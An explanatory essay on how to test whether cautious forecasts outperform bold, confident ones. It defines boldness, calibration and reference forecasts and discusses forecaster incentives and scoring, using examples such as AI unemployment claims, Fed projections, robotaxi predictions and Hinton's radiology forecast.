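# Do Cautious Predictions Hold Up Better Than Bold, Confident Ones? How to Test It

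## What the observation says, and the terms needed to test it

A forecast is a claim about the future that later events can settle, such as "it will rain in Lyon tomorrow". People who review old forecasts often get the impression that the modest ones, which expected little to change, have held up, while the dramatic ones, made with great certainty, look foolish. Online, people shorten this to the slogan "nothing ever happens". The impression has some support among researchers too. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has run forecasting tournaments since the mid-1980s, told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's radio show, that people expect more change in the short term than there is. He added that they expect too little change in the long term, which people who use the slogan tend to overlook.

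Cautious predictions may seem to hold up better even if cautious people are no better at predicting. Cautious people may make easier claims, bold people may overstate their chances of being right, or readers may remember little besides the spectacular failures.

### Two forecasts of the same number

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in an interview on 28 May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Three weeks later, the US Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) gave a median projection of 4.5% unemployment for the last quarter of 2026, with a 70% range of 3.1% to 5.9%. On 4 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *The Employment Situation* that the rate for November was 4.0%.

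So the cautious forecast aged well and the dramatic one did not. Comparisons like this usually stop there, and nobody has measured anything yet.

Amodei's five-year window opened in May 2025 and doesn't close until May 2030. He also said only that it "could" happen, without giving a probability, and no outcome can refute that. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, describes him softening his position in May 2026, when he argued that automating most of a job may leave people doing far more of the rest, and hardening it again in June.

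The Federal Reserve's projection is less impressive than it looks. An unemployment rate of 4.0% is well inside the 70% range, but it is lower than the projections of all nineteen officials who took part, which ran from 4.3% to 4.7%. Fourteen of them thought the risks were weighted toward higher unemployment, and none thought they were weighted toward lower. The rate in May 2025 was 4.2%, according to the economics blog Calculated Risk (2025). A forecast that repeated that figure would so far be off by 0.2 points, against 0.5 for the central bank, with December's figure still to come. The officials also projected 4.5% for the end of 2025, and the rate that November was exactly 4.5%, so they did better than the repeated figure in that comparison. Two comparisons with opposite results are not enough to choose between the methods.

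Cautious claims can be as hard to test as dramatic ones. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote, "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", and added that he meant higher because of AI. If the rate rises to 5% by July 2027, someone defending the prediction could argue that the rise isn't noticeable, or that AI didn't cause it.

Judges also disagree about what has happened. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share, in a sentence that didn't specify which market. It often tops lists of the worst technology predictions. Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, part of a summary of a book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, puts the iPhone's share at 42% of the American smartphone market and 6% of the world market for all mobile phones.

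Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who grades his own 2018 predictions every January, predicted that no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off would run in a major US city before 2032. Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, now has a service in San Francisco that, he concedes, "looks and feels like this". But Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, does not count his prediction as a miss, because remote staff still help the cars out of trouble. He may well be right about the engineering, but he is grading his own prediction, and a passenger would probably mark it wrong.

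### The terms

*Stated confidence* is the probability a forecaster publicly gives a claim, either in numbers, such as the central bank's 70%, or in words such as "will" or "likely". It may differ from what the forecaster privately believes. Zucker's essay *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* describes how the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper told her family in early February 2020 to plan for quarantine, while her published writing about the coronavirus was more guarded. A tester can score only what she published.

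A *base rate* is how often events of a given kind happen. In the five fourth quarters from 2020 to 2024, US unemployment averaged between 3.6% and 6.7%, so the base rate of unemployment at 10% or more is zero in five. Counting months instead of fourth quarters changes the answer, since unemployment passed 14% in April 2020. Every base rate depends on a decision like this about which events to count as alike.

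A *reference forecast* is the probability of the same claim according to a simple method or the general opinion at the time, fixed without knowledge of the outcome. One adequate method is to predict the same value as last month, give or take the typical error. The version of its projections that the Federal Reserve sent to Congress lists the typical error of summer forecasts made from 2005 to 2024. For unemployment, it is 1.4 percentage points for the following year and 1.9 for the year after that. If the forecast is centred on 4.2% and errors follow a bell curve, the method gives about a 67% chance of a rate between 3.1% and 5.9% in late 2026, and roughly a one in 900 chance of a rate of 10% or more in late 2027.

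*Boldness* is how unlikely the claim was under the reference forecast. By the calculations above, the central bank's range was hardly bold, and unemployment of 10% in late 2027 was extremely bold. The one-in-900 probability for the unemployment claim is surely too small, because bell curves understate the chance of crashes like that of 2020 and Amodei's window runs two years longer, but the claim stays bold under any sensible correction. A *cautious claim* is a claim of small or expected change, to which the reference forecast already gave a high probability.

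Whether a prediction is bold depends on what it is compared with, so a tester has to state the comparison. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen have come due, and none of those has come true. Compared with the executives' optimism, the later dates Brooks gave in January 2018 were bold, and he recalls that many readers thought him very pessimistic. The same dates might look cautious when compared with how fast earlier technologies spread.

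*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. In an example from AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a forecaster who is 80% sure of each of many claims, and right about 80% of them, is well calibrated. Calibration describes a set of forecasts, and a single forecast reveals very little about it. Tetlock says that before the 2016 US presidential election, the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance and the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. Her loss counts against the 98% forecasts, but something with a 30% chance happens three times in ten, so her loss alone does not show that the 70% was a mistake.

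### How much change, and how surely

The popular saying criticizes people who announce with complete certainty that everything will change. This combines the size of the claimed change with the certainty of the claim, which can vary separately. Zucker gives the example of the claim that AI systems hostile or indifferent to humanity will cause its extinction. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, give this about a 12% chance of happening by 2050. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the probability near 99%, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz around 70%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball under 1%. They are all judging the same enormous change, so the claim is equally bold against any one reference forecast, and only their confidence in it differs.

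A *hyperconfident prediction* is a claim that its author states as certain or nearly certain when the evidence at the time did not support that confidence. Elon Musk's April 2019 prediction about robotaxis is a standard example. The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) reported that he felt "very confident" Tesla would have autonomous robotaxis the next year, and that he said more than a million would be on the road. According to Brooks's scorecard, Tesla started a service in Austin in 2025 with about thirty cars, each with a company employee in the front passenger seat. How bold the prediction was depends on its exact wording. Fortune (2019), covering the same event, reported that Musk expected more than a million Teslas to have the technology ready by mid-2020, to be used once the company switched it on. That is a much less bold claim than a million working robotaxis, since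 he also said that every Tesla then in production already had the hardware.

A prediction that little will change can also be hyperconfident. On 31 January 2020 Vox asked on Twitter whether the new coronavirus would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No." The evidence at the time could not support that answer. A week later Piper argued in the same outlet that it was too soon to reassure anyone. She did not foresee the pandemic either (her bad case was a death toll in the tens of thousands), but she claimed to know much less.

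The reverse combination is a dramatic possibility given a low probability. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems (2025)* reports a survey that asked AI researchers and members of the public by what year there would be a 10% chance of AI systems with subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. The median answer in both groups was 2030. Respondents could not choose "never" in that version of the question, which may have pulled the dates forward. Still, 10% by 2030 is a bold forecast but not an obviously overconfident one. If 2030 passes and no such system exists, the forecast has not failed, since nine in ten events given a 10% chance should not happen. A 10% chance is also large enough to matter. Zucker compares it to an asteroid with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth, which any sane government would prepare for.

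| | The forecaster leaves room for doubt | The forecaster is all but certain |
|---|---|---|
| **Little or no change** | Federal Reserve, June 2025: unemployment between 3.1% and 5.9% in late 2026, at about 70% | Vox, January 2020, as quoted by Zucker: the coronavirus will not be a deadly pandemic |
| **Large change** | Median answer in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*: AI with subjective experience by 2030, at 10% | Musk, April 2019, as quoted by The Truth About Cars: over a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year |

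Most stories about forecasts that aged well compare the upper left cell of this table with the lower right. Those cells differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot show whether Musk's forecast failed because he claimed too much or because he was too sure. Separating the two explanations requires many claims from the other two cells.

### Three versions of the observation

The weakest form of the observation is that bold claims come true less often than cautious ones. This is nearly true by definition, since a bold claim is one that a sensible method rated unlikely. It can fail only where the reference forecast was badly off, as sometimes happens. In January 2018, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times in about eight years. A forecast of more than 500 further flights in the next eight years would have sounded wild, but Brooks, who did not expect that many, now counts 582 flights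 in total.

A second version is that bold claims come true less often than the people making them said they would. This is a charge of overconfidence, and testing it requires the stated probabilities. Tetlock found that events political experts called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. But that figure groups claims by confidence, not boldness. The experts could have been just as overconfident when they predicted calm as when they predicted upheaval, so a test has to look at the two kinds of prediction separately.

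Most people take the observation to mean that cautious forecasters know more. Tetlock imagines a television producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia, one who is certain of a fundamentalist coup within a couple of years and one who thinks the status quo will probably continue. The second expert will be right far more often, but so would someone who knew only that most governments survive most years. To show that the second expert knows more than that, his probabilities would have to be more accurate than that simple rule across many countries or questions.

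An invented example shows how the three can differ. Suppose two forecasters publish a hundred claims each. The cautious one picks claims to which the reference forecast gives 90%, says 90%, and sees ninety come true. The bold one picks claims to which the reference gives 5%, says 60%, and sees thirty come true. The bold claims came true less often than the cautious ones, and half as often as their author said. But only the bold forecaster showed knowledge beyond the reference forecast, because those claims came true six times as often as the reference implied, while the cautious forecaster's claims came true exactly as often as it implied. If the bold forecaster had said 30% instead of 60%, the forecasts would not have been overconfident, although seventy of the hundred claims would still have failed.

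A tester works in a fixed order. The first step is to rewrite each prediction as a claim with a date and a threshold that an outsider could check, and to note how sure its author was. The tester then collects the predictions by a rule that ignores how they turned out, and gives each claim a reference forecast, based on what people knew at the time, to judge how bold it was. Next, the tester looks up the outcomes and scores the forecaster against the reference, with tools such as the Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened). Only then does it make sense to ask how much of the difference between cautious and bold forecasters comes from skill.

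## Why bolder claims fail more often

Bold claims would fail more often than cautious ones even if all forecasters had the same knowledge. Some of the reasons are arithmetic, and others involve how people read evidence and what forecasters get paid for.

### More of the same thing

Suppose the best available forecast is that a company's sales will rise 10%, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About two thirds of outcomes then fall between 0% and 20%. A prediction that sales will rise at all has an 84% chance of coming true, a prediction that they will rise more than 20% has a 16% chance, and a prediction that they will rise more than 30% has a 2.3% chance.

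The percentages depend on the bell curve, but the stronger claim cannot be the more probable one under any curve, because every rise of more than 30% is also a rise of more than 20%. Deadlines work the same way, since anything that happens by 2027 has also happened by 2030. Even if two analysts agreed on the whole curve, the one who published "sales will rise" would build a far better record than the one who published "sales will rise by more than 30%".

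Predicting no change is bold when the evidence points to a large change, though people who like to say that nothing ever happens tend to treat it as cautious. "Sales will barely move" is a rival to "sales will jump", not a weaker version of it. In this example, sales have only a 24% chance of ending within 5% of where they started, compared with a 69% chance of rising by more than 5%.

### Stories with many steps

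Dramatic predictions often come as stories in which one event leads to another. If a story has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each of them likely and may not notice that the whole story is unlikely.

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) give the example of a construction schedule. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody goes on strike and the weather causes no delays. Each disturbance is improbable, but the chance of at least one can be substantial, and people judge that chance poorly by intuition. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long such projects usually take (the base rate) instead of going through the steps. The wording of the question can also help, because asking by what percentage a project will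 overrun its budget reminds people of earlier overruns, whereas asking what it will cost makes them think about the details of the case.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is reliable only if the steps are independent. If all five depend on the same technical breakthrough, the whole story could be as likely as any single step, which is 80%. Multiplying also gives the chance of only one story. The outcome may have several ways of coming about, so showing that one is improbable does not show that the outcome is. An outcome with five independent routes to it, each with a 20% chance, has a 67% chance of happening.

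Sometimes the calm prediction is the one that requires several things to happen. For the new coronavirus to stay small in early 2020, as Vox's "No" implied, both China and the other countries it reached had to contain it. In the article that Zucker quotes, Piper pointed out that nobody knew whether either would happen.

### Weak evidence at face value

How far should a piece of evidence move a forecast? Suppose the thing to predict varies around a known average, with variance V (the average squared distance from that average). A forecaster gets one signal, equal to the true value plus a random error with variance E, and moves the forecast a fraction k of the way from the average to the signal. That leaves out a share 1 − k of the true deviation and lets in a share k of the error, so the average squared miss is

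(1 − k)²V + k²E,

which is smallest when k = V / (V + E). This fraction is the reliability of the signal. The best forecast is therefore

average + reliability × (signal − average).

If the error in a signal has twice the variance of the quantity being predicted, the signal's reliability is one third, so a signal 3 points above the average supports a forecast only 1 point above it. Statisticians call this adjustment toward the average shrinkage. A forecast needs more shrinkage as the signal gets less reliable, from none if the signal is perfectly reliable to all the way to the average if it is worthless.

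People find this rule hard to follow. Kahneman and Tversky describe an editor who likes a manuscript better than 95% of recent novels of its type, and so would probably expect its sales to be in the top 5%. The editor would also readily admit that book sales are very hard to predict. If they are, the sales forecast should be somewhere between the top 5% and the average novel, and it should be closer to the average the worse editors are at spotting bestsellers.

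Kahneman and Tversky had tested this kind of reasoning a few years earlier in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They gave 114 psychology graduate students a short personality sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly and rather unsociable young man, and asked them to rank nine fields of graduate study by how likely he was to be in each. The sketch was supposedly based on psychological tests he had taken in high school. More than 95% of the students thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities and education, although a separate group had guessed that about 7% of graduate students were in computer science and 20% in humanities and education. The students ranked the fields this way even though they didn't trust such tests. Their median estimate was that predictions based on them would pick the right field 23% of the time.

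In a follow-up, the experimenters told one group that predictions from sketches like these were right about 55% of the time, and told another group 27%. The first group gave their top choice an average probability of 70%, compared with 56% in the second group, but the second group's rankings were no closer to the base rates. So telling people that the sketches were less reliable lowered their confidence but didn't make their predictions less bold.

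A third experiment shows that even a worthless description can lead people to ignore the proportions they have been given. Experimenters told one group that a file described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, told another group the reverse, and asked both to estimate the chance that a given person was an engineer. One description was of Dick, a married man of high ability whose colleagues liked him, and the experimenters wrote it to reveal nothing about his job. The median estimate for Dick was 50% in both groups. The last question was about someone picked at random, with no description, and the median estimates were 30% in the first group and 70% in the second, which is correct.

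These participants were students and paid volunteers working on puzzles, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professional forecasters, but its direction seems to. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that individual forecasters revise their predictions too far, for inflation and other economic variables, and in the euro area too. Misreading the evidence may not be the only cause, because forecasters also have reasons to publish numbers they don't believe.

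### The rewards for standing out

Suppose twenty people compete for a newspaper prize for correctly predicting next year's economic growth. Nineteen give the consensus figure, which has a 60% chance of being right. They would have to split the prize, so each can expect to win 3.2% of it on average (60% divided by nineteen). The twentieth alone gives a figure with a 10% chance of being right, and so can expect 10% of the prize, about three times as much, for a forecast one-sixth as likely to be right.

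Others would copy the dissenter, which would shrink the advantage. The advantage disappears once about three of the twenty dissent, because three people sharing a 10% chance get 3.3% each, while the seventeen sharing a 60% chance get 3.5% each.

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who all know the same facts and agree on the probability of every outcome. If employers pay only for accuracy, everyone publishes the average. If employers pay only for publicity, and those who got the figure right share the publicity, the forecasts spread out until they match the probabilities, so that an outcome with a 5% chance attracts 5% of the forecasters. Newspaper readers would then see disagreement among forecasters who hold the same beliefs.

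One study looked at 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth from 1976 to 1995, which the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators had collected each December for the following year. Large industrial companies use forecasts for their own planning and should care about accuracy, whereas independent consultants depend on publicity for business. The independents' forecasts differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average, compared with 0.37 for the industrial companies. The independents also had the largest errors. The consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records, and none of the four firms that beat it in the first decade beat it again in the second.

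This evidence is indirect, as Laster and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who leaves a bank to start a consultancy under their own name may trust their own judgment more than other people do, and so stray from the consensus without seeking publicity. The type of employer also explained only a tenth of the variation in how far forecasts strayed from the consensus.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, found that a winner-take-all contest leads forecasters with equally reliable private signals to exaggerate them. An honest forecast sits at the peak of the forecaster's own probability curve, where the curve is flat, so moving slightly away from it barely lowers the chance of being right. Moving away from the crowd near the average also means sharing the prize with fewer people. For a signal of +3 with reliability one third, the honest forecast is +1, but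 their formula for the contest gives +1.5.

Prizes of this kind reward boldness, and audiences seem to reward stated confidence as well. *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results* (Moore, 2013) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Gary Wells staged a theft and tested whether eyewitnesses could identify the culprit. Jurors found the more confident witnesses more persuasive, although confidence was nearly worthless as a guide to whether an identification was right. Television audiences, unlike jurors, can eventually check whether a claim was right, but this doesn't appear to matter much. In July 2012 the commentator Pat Buchanan predicted that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would be gone by Labor Day, less than two months away. He was wrong, as he often was, and according to Moore, Fox News kept featuring his views.

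Tetlock found that famous experts forecast worse than less famous ones. He told Knowledge at Wharton that an expert who wants media attention should be strident and claim to know more than they do. When forecasters can win a prize for being different and an audience for being sure, one would expect to see hyperconfident predictions in the newspapers, whatever the forecasters privately think.

### The rewards for playing safe

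Cautious forecasters have incentives too. In Zucker's account, Piper toned down her published warnings because she did not want to sound alarmist or get ahead of health officials who were still calling the risk low. If she had been wrong in public, she would have faced the consequences immediately and alone. Zucker also criticizes the "reflexive hedge", when someone insists that nobody can know and declines to form a view. This looks like humility, and it guarantees that the person is never wrong.

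Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a wish to look well informed can produce the same timidity. Suppose an audience assumes that forecasts are honest, so that each one blends common knowledge with the forecaster's private evidence. The audience infers that evidence from the forecast, and later rates the forecaster by how close the evidence was to the truth. A forecaster whose evidence pointed to +3 expects the truth to be around +1, and so wants the audience to think the evidence pointed to +1. An honest forecaster with evidence pointing to +1 would publish +0.33, so this forecaster publishes +0.33 too, which hides most of what the evidence revealed.

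A wary audience would see through this. Forecasters then cannot convey all their evidence, they find, and their published forecasts are vaguer than they could be but not biased in either direction. In a laboratory test of the theory, *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people who cared about their reputation reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. That makes sense, since there was less of a common opinion for them to follow.

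Most real forecasters want both to win and to look sound. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combined the two motives in one model and found that forecasters are honest only when the motives cancel exactly. Which motive is usually stronger is an open question. Two of the studies of financial analysts that the researchers review found exaggeration, while another, on recommendations to buy or sell shares, fits herding better. Some evidence suggests that analysts herd less as they gain experience, perhaps because young analysts still have to build a reputation.

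Clustered forecasts are weak evidence of herding, because honest forecasts based on a signal with reliability one third have only a third of the variance of the outcomes. In a boom or deep recession, everyone's forecast will have been too moderate, even the forecasts of people who published exactly what they believed.

Honest shrinkage can also make the consensus too cautious. Suppose twenty forecasters each get a separate signal with reliability one third, and each correctly moves a third of the way toward it. Their average forecast then moves a third of the way toward the average signal. But the errors in the twenty signals largely cancel out, so the average signal has a reliability of about 91%, and the average forecast should have moved nearly the whole way. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* similarly finds that average forecasts revise too little, even though individuals revise too much. Simple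 models in which forecasters rationally weigh noisy information can explain the first result but not the second.

### Claims that say almost nothing

A forecaster can make a prediction more likely to be right by making it less precise. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, compare three forecasts of next year's inflation: 5%, 4–6% and 2–20%. The last is the most likely to be right, but it is nearly useless to anyone negotiating a wage or choosing a mortgage.

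In one of their experiments, people saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the answer was 159. When asked which estimate was better, 90% chose the first, although only the second contained the answer. Their choice was reasonable, because the narrow range was far more useful and its middle was slightly closer to the answer, off by 14 rather than 16.

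Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* describes a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, in which a coarser estimate is more likely to be right but tells the listener less. Listeners can reward a forecast for being informative as soon as they hear it, but they can't reward its accuracy until the outcome is known, and by then they may no longer be paying attention.

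People give up accuracy for narrower ranges even when asked to be nearly certain. Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions, and the ranges contained the answer 43% of the time. The typical participant's ranges would have had to be seventeen times wider to reach 95%. An estimate of 200–260 million for the population of the United States, for example, would have become "somewhere between less than zero and 740 million". Students who saw such widened ranges in class called them worthless.

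The original ranges were badly calibrated as 95% confidence ranges, but people did give wider ranges when they knew less. For the typical participant, the correlation between the width of the range and the size of the error was about 0.76, so a listener could have ignored the "95%" and used the width as a rough guide to the likely size of the error.

Precision doesn't always come from knowledge, however. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise an answer to give, and found that those who knew little often gave precise answers they had little confidence in. When "don't know" was an option, they could choose that instead.

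### Whether caution is a sign of knowledge

None of these reasons by itself implies that cautious forecasters know more. Making a forecast's threshold more extreme or adding steps to its story lowers its chance of coming true, whoever makes it. Incentives affect what people publish, and the consultant with the startling growth forecast may have had the same information as the economist at the car company.

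Shrinkage comes closest, because giving evidence its proper weight is a skill. But a forecaster can make modest predictions either by weighing the evidence properly or by having none. The table compares five ways of treating the same kind of signal, which has a reliability of one third. The squared errors are averaged over many forecasts and scaled so that always predicting the average scores 1.

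| What the forecaster does | Forecast after a signal of +3 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal and predicts the average | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shades it to protect a reputation | +0.33 | 0.81 |
| Gives it the weight it deserves | +1 | 0.67 |
| Exaggerates it to win a contest | +1.5 | 0.75 |
| Takes it at face value | +3 | 2.00 |

The forecaster who ignores the signal has half the error of the one who takes it at face value. The cautious forecaster therefore has the better record, although they know nothing and the bold one has real evidence. In this example, the forecaster who exaggerates to win a contest also loses less accuracy than the one who shades their forecast to look sound.

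A reader who knew the average could correct the face-value forecaster's predictions by dividing each one's deviation from the average by three. The corrected predictions would be the best in the table. No reader could correct the predictions of the forecaster who ignored the signal, because they contain no information from it.

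## Turning predictions into claims that can be scored

Few published predictions come with a checkable claim, a stated probability and a reference forecast. For each prediction, the tester therefore writes down five things before looking up what happened:

1. the forecaster's exact words and their date
2. a claim, drawn from those words, that an outsider could settle
3. the deadline
4. the stated confidence
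5. the reference forecast

The exact words of a prediction matter because paraphrases can change the claim, and each version then needs a different test. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning was "going to do better than radiologists". He added, "It might be 10 years". Fortune (2026) gives this as five years "(or 10 at most)", which turns his doubt about the date into a second deadline. *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the prediction as AI doing everything radiologists can do.

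### Writing the claim

A yes-or-no prediction with a deadline can still be hard to score if its terms are ambiguous. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a question on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called that a suit, while others pointed out that it had no tie and wasn't a matching set. More than $200 million had been traded by the time a vote settled on "No", and many traders were furious.

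The claim also has to name a source that will publish the answer. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions and paid an expert forecaster to check 100 chosen at random. Nobody could settle three of those because the named source did not have the data. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. Naming a second source in advance would guard against this.

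When a prediction is about a quantity, it helps to divide all the possible outcomes into ranges beforehand. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* describes how Tetlock did this in his long study of political experts. A question might offer economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert would divide ten points among the three to show how probable each one was.

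Careful wording does not prevent all disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket questions, half of which had been disputed, and asked them to pick out the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that disputes come mostly from messy events and conflicting reports, which the rules don't reveal. So the tester should also decide in advance who will rule on cases that nobody foresaw.

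### Putting a number on "likely"

When forecasters use words instead of numbers, the tester can use published data on how people read those words. More than 5,000 people gave percentages to 19 phrases for Kucharski's *CAPphrase* dataset. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated a median of 100% for "will happen" and 75% for "likely". Four fifths of readers gave "will happen" 91% to 100% and "likely" 60% to 85%. They disagreed far more about hedges, with "could happen" ranging from 15% to 60% and "realistic possibility" from 25% to 80%. Most respondents were British or American and well educated, so other readers may differ more.

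Some organisations define their own probability terms. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) compares scales on which "likely" means 60–90% for NATO, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, and 66–100% for the UN's climate panel. If a forecaster was using such a scale, the tester should use it too, even where ordinary readers would understand the term differently. For example, the British government's "realistic possibility" means 40–50%, but the median reader takes it to mean 60%, according to Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. Meanings also vary by field. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, perhaps because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high.

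For everyone else, a reasonable rule is to use the median reading, then repeat the analysis with the low and high ones. Suppose a columnist writes that each of fifty events "could happen", and ten of them do. If "could happen" means 40%, the median reading, the columnist was overconfident. If it means 15%, the low reading, the columnist was slightly too cautious. When the result flips like this, it depends on the reading chosen, and the tester should report that the columnist's confidence can't be scored.

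Asking forecasters afterwards what they meant won't solve the problem. Collins reports that many of Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than they actually gave.

### Four reference forecasts for one claim

Suppose sales of a new device have been growing 40% a year, and someone predicts that they will at least double within two years. The table gives four reference forecasts for this case. The first three assume errors of the same typical size, with a standard deviation of 0.35 in the logarithm of sales.

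| Reference forecast | What it implies for sales in two years | Chance that sales double |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Same as now | 2% |
| Trend extrapolation | 1.96 times as high | 48% |
| Median of a survey of specialists, who expect 20% growth a year | 1.44 times as high | 17% |
| Market price | A contract that pays $1 if sales double costs 30 cents | 30% |

The prediction that sales will double is very bold if the baseline is no change, but close to a coin toss if the baseline is the existing trend. The opposite prediction, that sales will not double, has a 98% chance of being right under the first baseline and 52% under the second, where it hardly counts as cautious. A tester who uses the no-change baseline for a fast-growing technology will therefore give bold forecasters a lot of credit for predicting growth that was already obvious.

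Trend extrapolation avoids that, but the tester has to choose a series and a starting year, and may choose generously. In 2001 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. Luu, a blogger who has graded the records of well-known futurists, points out that the actual rise was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide rise came from reducing early deaths, which can't continue indefinitely.

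A survey median shows what informed people thought at the time, and departing from it is closest to the everyday meaning of "bold". But surveys are rare for old predictions, and a consensus can be too timid when honest forecasters each hold only a little evidence. Market prices are the highest standard. Bosse and colleagues exclude questions such as whether a share will pass a given price, because they wouldn't expect any forecaster to beat an efficient market consistently. Measured against a market price, a bold claim is one that people with money at stake thought improbable, but most claims have never had a market.

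For quantities with a history, the trend is usually the best main reference, because anyone could have extended it from past data. The tester should fix the method for the whole collection, use only data available on the day of each prediction, and repeat the analysis with a second reference. If cautious forecasters do better only against a reference of no change, the tester should report that.

### Rating boldness without knowing the result

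Many claims have no data series, so people have to judge how unlikely they seemed when they were made. Knowing the outcome distorts that judgment. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but local roads would still be conventional. A volunteer graded the first half false and the second true. In a discussion of the results, the volunteer wrote that the second half seemed trivial, then wondered whether that was only hindsight.

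The tester should give raters the claim, its date and a page of facts from the time, but leave out the author's name and the outcome. A rater who knows that Elon Musk made a prediction may rate it as bolder than the same words from a transport ministry.

Raters can't be fully blind to how famous predictions turned out, since they all know, for example, that hospitals still employ radiologists. The tester can ask raters which claims they recognised and check whether leaving those out changes the result. Language models used as raters can have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) flagged 154 of 568 forecasting questions as probable leaks because three models all answered them correctly with more than 95% confidence, though some of those questions may just have been easy.

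At least two people should rate each claim, and the tester should report how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters sort 50 claims into bold and cautious. Each calls 20 of them bold, and they agree on 40 claims, or 80%. Raters who sorted at random in those proportions would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Now suppose each rater calls only five claims bold, and never the same ones. They still agree on 80% of the claims even though they share no idea of what "bold" means, but chance agreement is now 82% and kappa is −0.11.

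In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, two language models sorted the 568 questions into five topics and agreed on 87.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.836. Boldness is harder to judge than topic, so a tester should expect less agreement on it, and should rewrite the rating instructions if kappa is near zero.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates the forecast in Hinton's remark from the advice. The forecast that AI would take over the diagnostic task was within Hinton's expertise. The advice to stop training radiologists also depended on hospitals, insurers, regulators and what radiologists do all day. That advice can be scored only through the forecast behind it, that hospitals would need fewer radiologists.

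| Reading of the forecast | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A program beats radiologists at finding one named condition in one kind of image | Error rates on the same scans | Probably true for some conditions |
| AI beats radiologists at reading the whole range of images they see | Error rates across a normal workload | False in 2021 and, on the evidence from 2025, probably false in 2026 |
| AI could do the whole job if regulators allowed it | Trials without a radiologist | False |
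| Hospitals need fewer radiologists | Jobs, training places, pay | False |

The first reading is the most charitable, but before scoring it the tester still has to name the condition and decide whether the program must beat the average radiologist or the best. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa, who found in 2025 that most radiology models detected a single finding in one type of image. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. That rules out the second reading for 2021. Gans adds that AI has done well where the data is clean, but that such cases are a minority.

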